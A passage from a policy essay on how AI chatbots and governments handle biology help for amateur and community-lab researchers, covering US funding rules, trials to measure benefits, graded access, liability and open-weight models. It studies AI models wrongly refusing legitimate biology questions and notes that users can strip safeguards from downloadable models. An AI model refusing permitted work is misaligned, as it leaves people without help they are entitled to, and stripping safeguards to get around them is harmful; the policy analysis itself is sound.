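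Benefits still count in borderline cases. If a project might fall into the banned category, the researcher and a committee at their institution must write a risk-benefit assessment before an independent body makes a recommendation. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines. Agency heads can also ask for a faster review in an emergency if the potential benefits exceed the risks. However, the policy gives no unit for measuring benefit. Institutions must review their risk-reduction plans every year, but they don't have to check whether the promised benefits arrived.

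Critics quoted in Huxiu's report disagree about the policy's likely effect. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the wording could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy will discourage infectious disease research in general. Both problems are likely when reviewers must balance risk and benefit without a common way to measure either.

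The rules bind only researchers and institutions that receive federal money for the life sciences. The United States Government defines a research institution broadly enough to include an association or a sole proprietor, so a community lab would qualify, but without federal funding it is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the same oversight. Batalis (2024) identified this gap in earlier policy in *Anticipating Biological Risk*. The main exception is still the registration of select agents, which is required regardless of funding.

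A pending revision of NIH's biosafety rules would still cover only institutions that NIH supports, according to NIH's summary of the changes (2026). NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes widening the rules from engineered DNA to all biohazards while cutting paperwork for low-risk research.

Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will monitor AI's use in biology instead of refusing to fund it. Purely computational research generally remains eligible for funding. The company that runs a chatbot therefore makes most of the decisions about what the chatbot may tell an amateur.

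Anthropic's and OpenAI's formal thresholds leave benefits out. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic did weigh biology users' frustration against a delay for everyone else, but it published no estimate of either. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has companies sort serious risks into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. A company might mention benefits when it explains why it accepts a risk, but serving more students wouldn't move its model into a lower tier.

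### Measuring what lay users gain

Lu and Lewis, in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, argue that talk of dual use leads policymakers to concentrate on limiting harm while damaging benefits as little as possible. They want governments to increase the benefits too, by paying for work that markets neglect, such as new antibiotics and treatments for very rare diseases. They also call for systems to monitor benefits, but they don't propose a measure or say whose benefits to count, so the idea needs much more detail before anyone could use it.

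Trials on legitimate tasks would give the clearest numbers. The Massachusetts trial was slow and expensive, but a trial of one harmless task from an evening class could be much cheaper. If half of beginners succeed without AI and 65% succeed with it, about 170 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several community labs could recruit that many in a year. But success at one short task is weak evidence that someone could complete a project that takes months.

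Such a trial could deliberately recruit amateurs and report results separately for people with and without biology degrees. Lu and Lewis don't propose this, and existing trials have mostly looked for novices. It would be hard to keep the control group from using chatbots at home. If 30% of that group secretly used one and gained as much as the AI group, a true benefit of 15 percentage points would look like 10.5. Keen members would be the most likely to volunteer, so the results might not apply to casual ones.

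A trial could also measure safe practice and lasting knowledge, which the Massachusetts trial left out. Observers could record spills, waste disposal and whether participants stopped to ask when they were unsure. Participants could also take a test without AI a month later. But people work more carefully when someone is watching, and serious accidents are too rare to measure in a trial of a few hundred people.

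Companies could measure wrongful refusals by type of user as well as by type of question, because the overall rate can be low even when the rate is very high among people whose hobby resembles research. BioTIER and RefusalBench can't reveal such a gap, because they use questions written by specialists. A company would need to know who its users are, and many amateurs would rather not say. Volunteers could donate their questions, but people annoyed by refusals might be more likely to volunteer, which would inflate the measured rate.

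Following real projects would come closest to measuring the benefits people care about. Amateurs could register a project before starting and report a year later whether it worked. The reports should include failures, as Foldit's developers did when they published how many protein designs they had tested. People whose projects fail have less reason to reply, so someone would need to follow up with them. A register also wouldn't show what the amateurs could have done without AI.

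Access programmes could solve that last problem with a lottery, as a university could for places on an iGEM team. If OpenAI had more suitable applicants for GPT-Rosalind than it could accept, it could draw lots and compare the projects of applicants who got access with those of applicants who didn't. The result would apply only to the kinds of applicant the programme accepts, so OpenAI would learn nothing about amateurs unless it let some of them apply.

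### Blocking subjects and approving people

A company can decide what to block by listing dangerous organisms or by describing dangerous abilities. Pannu and colleagues prefer the second approach for testing AI models. They accept that lists make rules easy to follow, but warn that lists miss new techniques and can give a false sense of security. The 2026 US policy similarly moved from a list of agents to a judgement about risk.

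That move is harder on amateurs, because a member of a community lab can look up an organism on a list but has no easy way to judge whether an experiment might have "significant negative societal consequences", the phrase used in federal policy. A company could combine the approaches by publishing a list of harmless subjects, like iGEM's White List, and applying a test based on abilities to everything else. In the basic sum, this protects the many harmless users and limits the block to requests where w might matter.

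The second choice is whether to judge the request or the person. Edward You represented the FBI when US officials wrote the 2010 guidance on screening DNA orders. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he recalls that they asked what people were ordering and with what intent. They developed lists and screening tools for the first question, where they had more expertise, but did much less about the second. He now thinks they should have invited people who understand logistics and relationships between customers and suppliers.

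AI companies have the same difficulty judging intent. Graded access lets them ask more about a person before offering more help, but they mostly use employment as the test. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, suggests instead requiring biosafety certifications or assurances before people can use models with high-risk biological abilities.

A certificate could suit trained amateurs better than an employer's letter if individuals could earn one. The retired virologist and the doctoral student could both take the course. But if only universities could issue certificates, the rule would exclude the same people as an affiliation requirement. A certificate also shows that someone knows about safe practice but reveals very little about their intentions, so it reduces accidents more than deliberate misuse.

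Community labs and competitions could also act as sponsors. A lab that knows a member could vouch for a specific project, and the AI company could then loosen its safeguards for that project alone. A sponsor sees the person, the materials and the work, so it has more information than a classifier or an AI company reading an application form.

But sponsors would have a conflict of interest, because a lab that depends on membership fees may hesitate to refuse a paying member. A sponsor can also miss the same risks as the company, just as iGEM's reviewer and the University of Minnesota's biosafety office both missed the gene drive. People who work at home would still have nobody to vouch for them unless they joined a lab. Some might join to get better AI help, which would bring them into contact with experienced colleagues.

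### More experiments and more accidents

GovAI argues that the debate about AI and biology focuses too much on deliberate misuse. AI lets more people attempt more ambitious work, which can lead to more accidents even if everyone means well. GovAI worries particularly about what it calls the grey zone of hobbyists, newcomers and poorly funded laboratories that handle dangerous materials outside or at the margins of standard safety rules.

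AI could also make each experiment safer by reminding a beginner to label a sample or explaining how to dispose of waste. But if AI tripled the number of amateur projects and halved the accident rate, total accidents would still rise by 50%. The rate would have to fall by two-thirds to keep the total constant. The benefits might triple as well, so more accidents wouldn't necessarily mean the public was worse off, particularly if most were small spills.

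GovAI acknowledges that most laboratory accidents have limited consequences. Few amateurs seem to have handled dangerous materials so far, so the argument mainly concerns what hobbyists might attempt with better help. That argument is still a good reason to build safety advice into ordinary answers, because such advice helps people who would never apply for vetted access.

A refusal can increase risk, because someone who asks how to handle a sample safely and gets no answer may go ahead anyway. If the question sounds risky, a model could withhold help with the experiment but still give general advice on protection and whom to ask. Companies would need to test whether people follow such advice, since a standard warning at the end of every answer soon becomes easy to ignore.

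GovAI also proposes a central register of accidents and near misses involving AI and biology. In 2016, NSABB's working group asked the US government to consider collecting data on laboratory safety incidents to guide policy on gain-of-function research. A register open to community labs could begin to fill the gap in their safety record, but volunteers will report mistakes only if they don't expect to lose their lease or AI access for doing so. The register would also need to record how much work people do, because accident counts could rise as the hobby grows even if the work became no more dangerous.

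### Liability and insurance

Liability and insurance can encourage care without anyone reviewing each request. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* explains that people who may have to pay for harm have a reason to prevent it, and that insurers can reward good practice through prices and conditions. GovAI likewise wants insurers, funders and investors to consider biosafety standards. An insurer might charge a community lab less if every member completed a safety course.

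Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations contribute. NTI, a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, points out that the AI developer knows what its model can do, the researcher knows the purpose, and the laboratory controls the experiment, but none of them has all the information. An infection can also cross borders and cause losses long after the original mistake, so it may be unclear which court should hear the case or which insurance policy should cover the losses.

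The damage could also far exceed what a lab can pay. If a community lab owns $50,000 of equipment and savings, a $500 billion epidemic would cost ten million times its assets. The lab would lose everything whether it caused a large fire or a global disaster, so liability encourages care about ordinary accidents but adds little protection against the worst ones. Compulsory insurance would help only if an insurer were willing to cover the loss, and most would presumably set a limit far below it.

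Liability could also make AI companies too cautious. In the first version of the basic sum, users gain $10 million and the expected harm is $5 million. If the company collects only $1 million of that benefit in fees but must pay for all the harm, it will withdraw the help even though the public would be better off with it. With no liability, it would have a financial reason to offer the help even at the higher estimate of $50 million in expected harm. To get the right amount of help, a regulator would have to count the users' benefit separately, because the company's accounts show only the fees.

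### Models that anyone can download

All these controls are weaker when a comparable model is available without them. Developers of open-weight models release the files that make them work, so people can run the models on their own machines and remove the safeguards. Lu and Lewis mention ESM3 and Evo 2, two open-source models trained on biological sequences, and note that only closed models can rely on built-in refusals. Downloadable general models also had low refusal scores in BioTIER.

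At the lower estimate of harm, the narrow block costs legitimate users $2 million and prevents $4 million of harm, for a net benefit of $2 million. If half of the malicious users it would have stopped can switch to an equally good open model, it prevents only $2 million of harm, and the net benefit falls to zero. If half of the legitimate users switch as well, their loss falls to $1 million, and the block has a net benefit of $1 million.

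Someone determined to cause harm probably has more reason to switch to an open model than a student with a passing question, and an amateur may lack the computer or the patience to run a large one. Open models could therefore weaken the block's protection faster than they restore the benefits lay users lose to it. But at the higher estimate of harm, the narrow block is still worth $18 million even if half of malicious users get around it and no legitimate users do.

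Batalis recommends safeguards at several stages because AI rules address only part of biological risk, and someone with a plan must still obtain materials and carry out the work. A Belfer Center report warns that the later stages have gaps too, because US rules for screening DNA orders don't bind the whole private market. Closing that gap would hinder a malicious user whichever AI model they had used, without affecting a student who only wanted an explanation.
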